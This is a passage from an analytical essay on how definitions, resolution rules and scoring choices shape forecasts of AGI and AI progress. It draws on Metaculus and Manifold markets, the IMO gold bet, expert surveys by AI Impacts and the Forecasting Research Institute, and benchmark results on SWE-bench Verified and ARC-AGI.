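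The second route gives developers a good deal of power, but a developer's statement counts on Metaculus only if it is about the listed criteria. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test. Brockman also did not mention model cars, which are part of the Metaculus criteria.

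Metaculus has tried economic growth as a measure of transformative AI. Its question *AGI before or after GWP growth rate of 25* traces Cotra's standard of a tenfold increase in growth to the industrial revolution, when growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. The question uses 25% annual growth as its marker, slightly below Cotra's. Another forecasting exercise defined transformative AI by any year in which world output exceeds 115% of its highest level in a previous year. An economy growing at 15% takes five years to double, about twice as long as Cotra's standard allows. One advantage of the 115% rule is that it doesn't count a rebound from a deep recession, because it compares output with its previous peak.

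Metaculus forecasters don't expect AGI, as the platform defines it, to bring growth on this scale quickly. Their median forecast for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, and the middle half of their forecasts runs from 3.4% to 11.6%, though only 35 people answered. Even 11.6% is below the growth required by the weakest of these definitions.

### Do forecasters answer the title or the criteria?

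The medians for both AGI questions have moved around, and not always in the direction that the news would suggest.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Both questions were still open on the last of these dates, when the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for weak AGI ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

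The expected wait for weak AGI was two years in October 2025 and still two years in June 2026. AI improved a great deal over those eight months, so someone forecasting what the question's title describes should have expected a shorter wait by the end. A constant wait makes more sense if forecasters think the systems are nearly ready and are guessing when somebody will bother to run the tests. The later drop of almost ten months fits this explanation less well.

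One forum commenter asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft's researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another replied that the question covers a particular list of criteria and has little to do with weak AGI. Forecasters who want a good score should follow those criteria, but people who cite the median forecast in a news story or funding proposal usually quote the question's title rather than its criteria.

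Some forecasters also appear to rely on the title. One admitted on a forum that they had bet hastily on a different AI market and read the details only after its price didn't move in response to a strong new model, which turned out to be ineligible.

Three of Metaculus's median forecasts also imply an odd sequence. The median date for weak AGI is September 2027, and the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is 28 months, which puts superintelligence in January 2030. The median date for the first "general AI system" is November 2030, ten months after that. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with more than 1,800 for each of the others. The sequence would make sense if superintelligence arrived before a robot dexterous enough to assemble a model Ferrari, which the "general AI system" question requires, but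 I would guess that few forecasters had that in mind.

Other markets have tried to match the title more closely by using looser rules. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its subject from the Metaculus question, whose median was then 18 October 2025, but was to be resolved by agreement among "industry experts". One trader bet on no because of the game and the unity requirement, while another refused to bet on these terms, saying that industry experts are biased. People traded on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* while its criteria were still a draft. One trader thought a Turing test was a poor criterion and would have accepted AI that could stand in for a remote worker. Seeing no clear criteria, the same trader assumed that the market would resolve yes only once AGI was obvious to ordinary people. Anyone who expected the draft Turing test to determine the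 resolution was therefore betting on a different event at the same price.

A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, concerns this mismatch. It resolves once Metaculus's stronger question does, and it resolves yes if the market's creator doesn't feel comfortable calling the system that met its criteria AGI. In April 2026 the market stood at 76%, but very little play money was behind that price, so it is only anecdotal evidence.

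### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasters disagreed about what counted even when the target was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. The contest looks like a much better target than AGI because it has fixed problems, human marking and a published threshold for a gold medal.

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers, argued about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano later wrote down the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, because he had given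 the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain log2(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

The two forecasts had slightly different targets from the start. Yudkowsky first gave his probability for the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest to build a gold-winning AI. He then noticed that its rules required developers to open-source the AI before the Olympiad began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said he would stand by his probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's summary required an AI built before the Olympiad it was tested on, working under the challenge's time limits.

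Traders noticed the difference between those versions. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Google DeepMind's system had reached silver level in 2024, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the system spent up to three days on some of them. As OpenAI's reasoning models improved, one trader argued that a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 paper, provided it had never seen the problems. Another bet 10,000 units of play money on no, citing the words "built before the IMO". Christiano eventually joined the discussion and ruled that only the 2025 contest could now count. He said he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

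In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level IMO results. OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 without tools or internet access. A company post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison described it as an experimental system that OpenAI wouldn't release for months. Google's model also worked within the time limit and without tools. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google waited until the following Monday. Under Christiano's post, one commenter thought OpenAI's announcement qualified as "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while another thought it was close but didn't yet meet the standards of the bet. The market rose to 93% and later resolved yes, with Christiano confirming.

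Markets with other conditions resolved differently. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which its creator judged, had resolved to yes by late July. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* excluded OpenAI's and Google's unreleased systems. Its creator resolved it to no, relying on MathArena, an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. When traders complained that better prompts might have got a public model to gold, the creator offered compensation for a mistaken resolution, which no other resolver has done as far as I know. Everyone who had bet on yes would get double their lost winnings if somebody found such a prompt and it worked again on the 2026 problems.

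Polymarket, a real-money market, ran a contract that would resolve yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025, according to its first sentence, which Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces with the rest of the contract. The contract then names two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize (a competition for AI models that their developers share publicly). Neither prize was open to a secret model. Over 900 traders exchanged about a million dollars in this market, and in the last trades a yes share cost a tenth of a cent. Anyone who bought yes because of the first sentence and held on had good reason to feel cheated, but those who bought no would also have had good reason if Polymarket had ignored its own sources.

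A trader in Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noted that real-money markets stood at 30% while Manifold stood at 70%. Someone replied that the real-money markets were probably about open-source models. The 40-point gap may therefore have come largely from different resolution rules rather than disagreement about AI.

Polymarket then reissued the contract for 2026 with the same wording and the same two sources. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows yes trading at 82 cents, with only 99 traders. Traders may have expected a publicly shared model to win one of the prizes, or they may have expected a more generous resolver this time, and the price is consistent with either explanation.

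Even an undisputed resolution would have told people less than they had hoped. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems both companies solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The same medal would have been more informative if the sixth problem had been easier. Christiano had partly anticipated this, giving a separate forecast of 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem and saying that a gold medal without solving that problem would change his mind less. Neither company solved problem 6 in 2025, which was consistent with that forecast.

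Christiano's separate forecast also had a definition problem. To avoid arguing afterwards about which problem was hardest, he used a mechanical rule that selected problem 6, or problem 3 if the two fell into certain subjects. Commenters pointed out that the rule might select an inequality that is hard for a teenager but trivial for a computer. Christiano agreed that this was a risk and that he should lose credit if it happened, though he would consider it a technicality.

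### Scott Alexander's image bet

The blogger Scott Alexander ran into trouble with a much simpler bet. In June 2022 he bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would master composition within three years. Image models of the time could draw a raven, a woman and a key, but tended to put the key in the wrong place when a prompt asked for all three. The two agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. A model would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was correct in every detail for at least three of the five prompts.

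In September 2022, three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so the prompts had used robots instead. Readers objected to the robots and to missing or misplaced details in several of the pictures. Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI then had his staff grade the pictures, and they agreed with the readers. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the deadline. In July 2025 he reported that the bet's judge, the writer Gwern, had ruled in his favour based on pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

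The bet's criteria were fairly good, with fixed prompts, a fixed number of attempts and a pass mark. But "right in every particular" was ambiguous enough to shift the date they were met by more than two years, in a bet that lasted three. The June 2025 deadline was late enough that Alexander won on both the generous and the strict reading. Had the bet ended in 2023, the two bettors would have had to settle whether a robot could count as a farmer.

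### Who decides on each platform

Metaculus's staff resolve most of its questions, and they can annul a question that turns out to have no fair answer. On Manifold, the creator of a market usually decides the outcome, but moderators can step in if needed, and some creators write this into their rules. Under the rules of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a market about a formal Turing test bet, an ambiguous outcome can be resolved by the moderators' consensus, or the market can be cancelled.

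Polymarket leaves most resolutions to outsiders. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, which they lose if they are wrong. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the proposal by posting a bond too, and if the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Critics complain that voters may also have money in the market being settled. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, names the sources for each contract in advance and makes the final decision itself.

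The same wording can resolve differently on different platforms. A Manifold creator can ask what traders meant, while a UMA voter mostly has to rely on the text and a guess about how other voters will read it. Sometimes the text doesn't help. In April 2026, after more than $170 million had been bet on a ceasefire between the US and Iran, Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported renewed doubts about whether platforms can settle their contracts cleanly. If platforms have trouble settling contracts on a ceasefire, they will have more trouble settling contracts on AGI.

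A popular way to avoid such arguments is to resolve the question using a leaderboard. Markets on which company has the best AI model often use LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LMArena has a setting called style control, which adjusts the scores for features that tend to win votes, such as length and formatting. Turning it on or off can change the order of the models, so when two companies are nearly level, a trader needs to know which setting will be used to resolve the market. The website's operator can also change the default while the contract is still open.

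Annulment is fairly rare on carefully written questions. In one Metaculus tournament for professional forecasters, 4 of 100 questions were annulled, close to the rate the human expert found in the study by Bosse and colleagues. Both sets covered many subjects besides AI, and most of their questions came due within months. These low rates are weak evidence about the AGI questions, which can stay open for decades while people argue about what they mean. Metaculus has scheduled its question on weakly general AI to close on 1 January 2200.

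## What expert surveys show about wording

People on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, so two questions may get different dates partly because different people answered them. A survey can avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. The research group AI Impacts has done this with machine-learning researchers since 2016, and its surveys are probably the best evidence of how much definitions affect forecasts of advanced AI.

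### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the largest published survey wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. They asked a random subset of respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, and asked others about "full automation of labor".

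- High-level machine intelligence requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- For full automation of labor, all occupations must be "fully automatable". An occupation meets that standard once unaided machines can do it better than people and at lower cost.

Both definitions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

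If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents predicted it would come 69 years later.

| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259 responses) | 2138 (97 responses) | 77 years |
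| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, then averaged the curves. These dates are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Forecasts depend much more on how a question is worded than on who answers it. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, the largest demographic difference that Grace and colleagues reported for this question.

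People who cite expert surveys mostly quote the earlier date, for tasks, rather than the later one, for occupations. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts led with a date of 2059 but warned that this left out the answers about occupations and was therefore probably too early as an overall estimate. Later writers have mostly dropped the warning. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

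### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts ran a second experiment on the same people. Half of them received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability for each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

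*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a 2019 survey, in which people who received fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The well-known date of 2047 therefore combines answers from two groups that differed by a factor of two.

The two effects add up. Adamczewski published the median answers before any curve-fitting:

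| What AI Impacts asked for in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

So a journalist could have written that AI researchers see a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at all work within 20 years, or that they see a 2% chance. Both would have been accurate reports of a median answer from the same survey. (The longest periods differ because of a slip in the 2016 questionnaire, which AI Impacts kept so that the waves would stay comparable.)

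### Why did occupations come so much later?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They list several possibilities, some of which look unlikely given the published data.

One possible explanation is that only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The others may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. But to lower a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, they would have had to give science only about a 7% chance of continuing undisturbed. That figure is rough because the medians come from separate groups, but it is hard to believe that a typical researcher was anywhere near that pessimistic.

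Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long employers would take to replace their staff. This mistake is easy to make. A RAND report by Sarma and colleagues describes full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly ruled out considering deployment. Language models drafted most of that report, but its human reviewers did not correct the description.

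The raw answers are consistent with a delay for adoption. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, the median answer for occupations was 35 years later than the median for tasks at 10%, and 50 years later at both 50% and 90%. The occupation forecast looks roughly like the task forecast with four or five decades added, although that would be a long delay even compared with the adoption of electricity in American factories.

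The answers about single occupations count against this explanation. Respondents asked about fixed periods gave a median 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 20 years, but only a 30% chance that they could do every task by then. Shops would also need time to adopt AI, so if the word "occupation" made people add decades for adoption, it should have lowered the retail estimate too.

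People asked about tasks may have pictured work done at a computer, while people asked about occupations may also have pictured physical jobs such as plumbing. But when AI Impacts asked the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and the sciences, with 77. Healthcare, management and the arts came next. Researchers may overestimate how hard their own profession is to automate, but these answers suggest that the physical limits of robots were not their main concern.

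A variant of this explanation fits better. People asked about "every task" may not think of the hardest ones. In the same survey, other respondents forecast 39 individual tasks, and the one they expected to take longest was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They gave this a 50% chance of happening within 27 years, three years later than the date for machines that can do every task. The two forecasts are inconsistent if "every task" includes mathematics. The people asked about full automation had just made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would hold out longer than most, so hard cases would have been fresh in their minds.

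AI Impacts found a similar effect in its questions about extinction. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median respondent in a separate group gave a 10% chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the wording of the second question specifies how the disaster would happen.

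The warm-up explanation would be easy to test. When AI Impacts asks people about every task, it could first ask half of them about the same four occupations and have them name a task that machines will master last. If their dates moved most of the way to 2116, the order of the questions would explain more of the gap than the definitions do. Until somebody runs that experiment, we can attribute the 69-year gap only to the whole block of questions, which includes the definition.

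The remaining possibility is that respondents have no stable forecast and make one up when asked. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable". Answers about the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. Adamczewski still recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 50% date of 2073. Pooling stops people from quoting whichever date they like, but it treats a difference in wording as if it were uncertainty about AI.

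Respondents can't have been answering entirely at random, because those asked about tasks and those asked about occupations reacted to news in the same way. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (the tasks question) fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation of labor (the occupations question) fell from 142 years to 93. Both drops are a little over a third. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave similar answers to the rest. Asking about occupations seems to have multiplied the wait by almost four in both surveys without changing the proportional effect of the news. The pattern is less consistent from 2016 to 2022, when the date for occupations moved 26 years later and the date for tasks hardly moved, but only 97 people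 answered the occupations question in 2016.

Some large changes in a definition seem to have little effect on forecasts. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues set a much easier target than the 2016 survey by replacing "every task" with "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant" and comparing machines with the median paid worker. The 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey under the same method of analysis. Opinion could have shifted in the three years between the surveys and cancelled out the effect, but respondents may also have read each definition as "human-level AI" and answered that.

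### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

These dates are now old. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, mentions a 2024 wave whose results were "coming soon", but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

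- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Fixing the comparison at 2025 is a sensible precaution, because professionals who use AI will presumably get better and would otherwise raise the standard AI has to meet. The target is easier than AI Impacts' in that it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, but harder in that AI has to beat very good professionals.

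The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates are conditional. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% in both groups. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. The expert medians therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%. Experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the unconditional date at around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional one.

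A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, in which AI outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher bar than the 90th percentile but doesn't require AI to meet it in every occupation. Panelists presumably answered the fuller version.

The panel also decides how its own question resolves. This avoids having to test AI in every profession, but it makes the forecast about when experts will agree that the system exists, which may be years after it is built. The panel began as a three-year project, so it isn't clear who will be voting in 2050.

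The Forecasting Research Institute once misreported a question of this kind. In its report on the panel's first surveys, it wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had actually forecast what share of the panel would choose that scenario. Someone sure of a 23-to-77 split would have answered 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. Readers spotted the error, and the institute corrected both the report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

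The 2026 survey also asked a question closer to transformative AI, using the journalist Nate Silver's scale of technological impact. The scale puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, while their medians for AGI imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Comparing a mean with medians is rough, but it suggests that experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture before most of them would call it AGI.

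*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. AI Impacts' wording is stricter, requiring AI to solve such a problem "without more input from humans". A proof that mathematicians and AI worked out together could therefore count for the panel but not for AI Impacts.

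### How the short-run questions have turned out

The panel also answers questions that resolve within a year or two, and so far AI has tended to beat the forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would be about two problems, so the experts' error can be described as three problems or as four or five years, and three problems sounds less dramatic.

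In the spring 2026 survey, the institute asked for the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest reported horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's forecast. The median expert expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Growing from 3.1 to 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, so the horizon would reach 8 hours in early 2027 at the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in 2025.

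The same pattern appeared in an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 38 short-run questions have resolved. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, and superforecasters did so by more than experts in the field.

The long-run dates may be too late as well, but benchmark results aren't enough to conclude this, because the step from benchmarks to jobs is exactly what people with early and late dates disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, with a small, statistically insignificant advantage for the later group.

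### What can a survey show before its questions resolve?

Asking the same people the same question again can show whether opinion has changed, whereas with new respondents a change of sample can look like a change of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question to 264 experts and superforecasters, who placed AI's impact in 2040 slightly higher on Silver's scale than they had nine months before. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave 49 respondents from the 2016 survey the original "every task" wording again, and their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. A new sample, given looser wording, put the date at 2060. The change among the returning respondents wasn't statistically significant, and with only 49 of them it would be rash to decide whether the 16-year difference between the two groups came from the definition or the sample.

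Randomising the wording can also show which parts of a definition forecasters respond to. If raising "90% of tasks" to "99%" moved the median by decades, a planner would know to ask which percentage matters for their decision. If it made no difference, respondents were probably forecasting something vaguer than the text. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Giving different wordings to random halves of the panel would show how much of that disagreement disappears when everyone has the same target in mind.

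We can't determine from survey results whether 2047 or 2116 is the better forecast, and waiting may not help much either. AI Impacts asked about feasibility, and its definition of full automation of labor requires only that "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation. If nobody has built a robot surgeon by 2047, researchers could still disagree about whether one was feasible, and the survey has no designated judge to settle the disagreement.

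## Benchmark scores

A program usually marks the answers on a benchmark, so it doesn't take a panel of experts to decide whether an AI scored 90%. The score is public within days of a model's release. But evaluators acting in good faith can get very different scores for the same model on the same test, and most tests stop being useful within a few years.

### From tasks to a published score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation built it and had about 500 members of the public play it. People can solve all of the games.

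The evaluator first has to pick the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games and 7.8% on a semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard and sends only to the companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so it expects lower scores on them. The gap may be chance, since there are so few games, or Sol may have learned something about the public games in training.

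Scores also depend on the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game got too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both scores are legitimate, since ARC Prize wanted to compare companies on equal terms, while OpenAI wanted to know how the model performs the way customers use it.

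Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a newer model at six levels of effort. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest level and 17.5% at "low", but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. An evaluator could therefore report either 62.7%, the best of the six runs, or 44.7%, their average. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level and 99.9% at best.

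Evaluators also limit a model's spending or token use. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more than $17,000, so strict enforcement would have given Astra a lower score or none. On FrontierMath, a model has to answer once it has used 660,000 tokens on a problem, and the conversation ends at a million.

ARC Prize runs each test once. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its runs. It would get full marks or nothing on a single attempt, and half marks if its score were averaged over many attempts. If an evaluator allowed five attempts and kept the best, it would get full marks 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

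The grader then turns behaviour into a number. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that it squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25% for the level. The score also depends on which person ARC Prize uses for comparison, and in spring 2026 the foundation switched from the second-best player on each level to the median one.

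Reported scores can change even after publication. When OpenAI launched Astra, Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five scores had changed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that the FrontierMath score listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Someone resolving a forecast on whether Fable 5.1 had reached 85% would have answered yes from the first version and no from the later two. TNW had itself compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

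### SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it solves the problem if its changes pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. In August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, and for the next year and a half, AI companies quoted scores on it in nearly every release.

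OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older OpenAI model couldn't solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the report left out.

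The other flaw was contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three leading models on the problems, and all three could give details of the original fixes from memory. Given little more than a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the bug report and the corrected code.

Contamination can hide faulty tests, because a model that has memorized the human fix can supply a function name that the tests require but the problem description omits. The audit's 59.4% comes to 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026, so it failed only 25 problems and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have passed some of those by guessing names from the project's conventions, but memorization is the more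 obvious explanation.

A forecast that some model would reach 95% has therefore come true, but this is weaker evidence of programming ability than its author probably hoped. A question that depends on the score OpenAI announces has a bigger problem, because OpenAI no longer reports one. The company recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer signs of contamination.

### ARC-AGI and its successors

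ARC Prize expects its tests to become less useful over time, because some semi-private tasks may leak whenever it sends them to a company. It therefore releases a new version roughly once a year. The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that at least two untrained people solved each task in ARC-AGI-2.

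| Test | Earlier best score | Best score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | below 1% (at launch, 2026) | 100% |

The November scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Ten models are now tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the benchmark can't distinguish between them.

Most of the problems with forecasting questions about these tests have concerned which systems count. In Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, a trader pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, but at a cost far above what the rules allowed. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved no because it depended on the winning entry in an annual competition. When a trader brought up a commercial model, someone asked what such models had to do with the market.

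A third market, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, looked safer because it used the official leaderboard, but ARC Prize then changed the human baseline and the maximum score for a level. The market's creator was "pretty annoyed", since people had traded on the old meaning, and would have preferred to resolve by the old rules. But ARC Prize doesn't publish results on the private games, so nobody outside it could work out scores under the old rules, and the creator adopted the new ones. The change raised scores by about half a point, which hardly matters for a 50% threshold but is about as much as GPT-5.5's entire score that spring (0.43%).

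Traders in another Manifold market argued about harnesses months before Astra. One had found a fairly simple harness that took Claude Opus 4.6 to about 80% on the public games. Another wanted to go by the leaderboard alone, assuming ARC Prize wouldn't use specialised software. In September the foundation began reporting results from companies' own memory features alongside the standard ones. Astra passed 50% on both, but with a threshold of 70% the answer would have depended on which result counted.

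### How far the harness moves the date

The date when an AI reaches 95% on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which harness the forecaster counts. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra reached that score in a result dated 2 September 2026. With the standard harness, Astra scored only 62.7%, so the forecaster has to extrapolate. OpenAI's best standard score had been Sol's 7.8% on 9 July, so it rose by 54.9 points in 55 days, or about a point a day. At that rate, the remaining 32.3 points would take until 4 October.

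Scores usually flatten out near the top, though. One way to allow for this is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and extend a straight line through those instead. The log-odds are −2.47 for 7.8%, 0.52 for 62.7% and 2.94 for 95%. They rose by 2.99 in 55 days. At that rate, the remaining 2.42 takes another 45 days, which gives 17 October. The date shifts by between a month and a month and a half.

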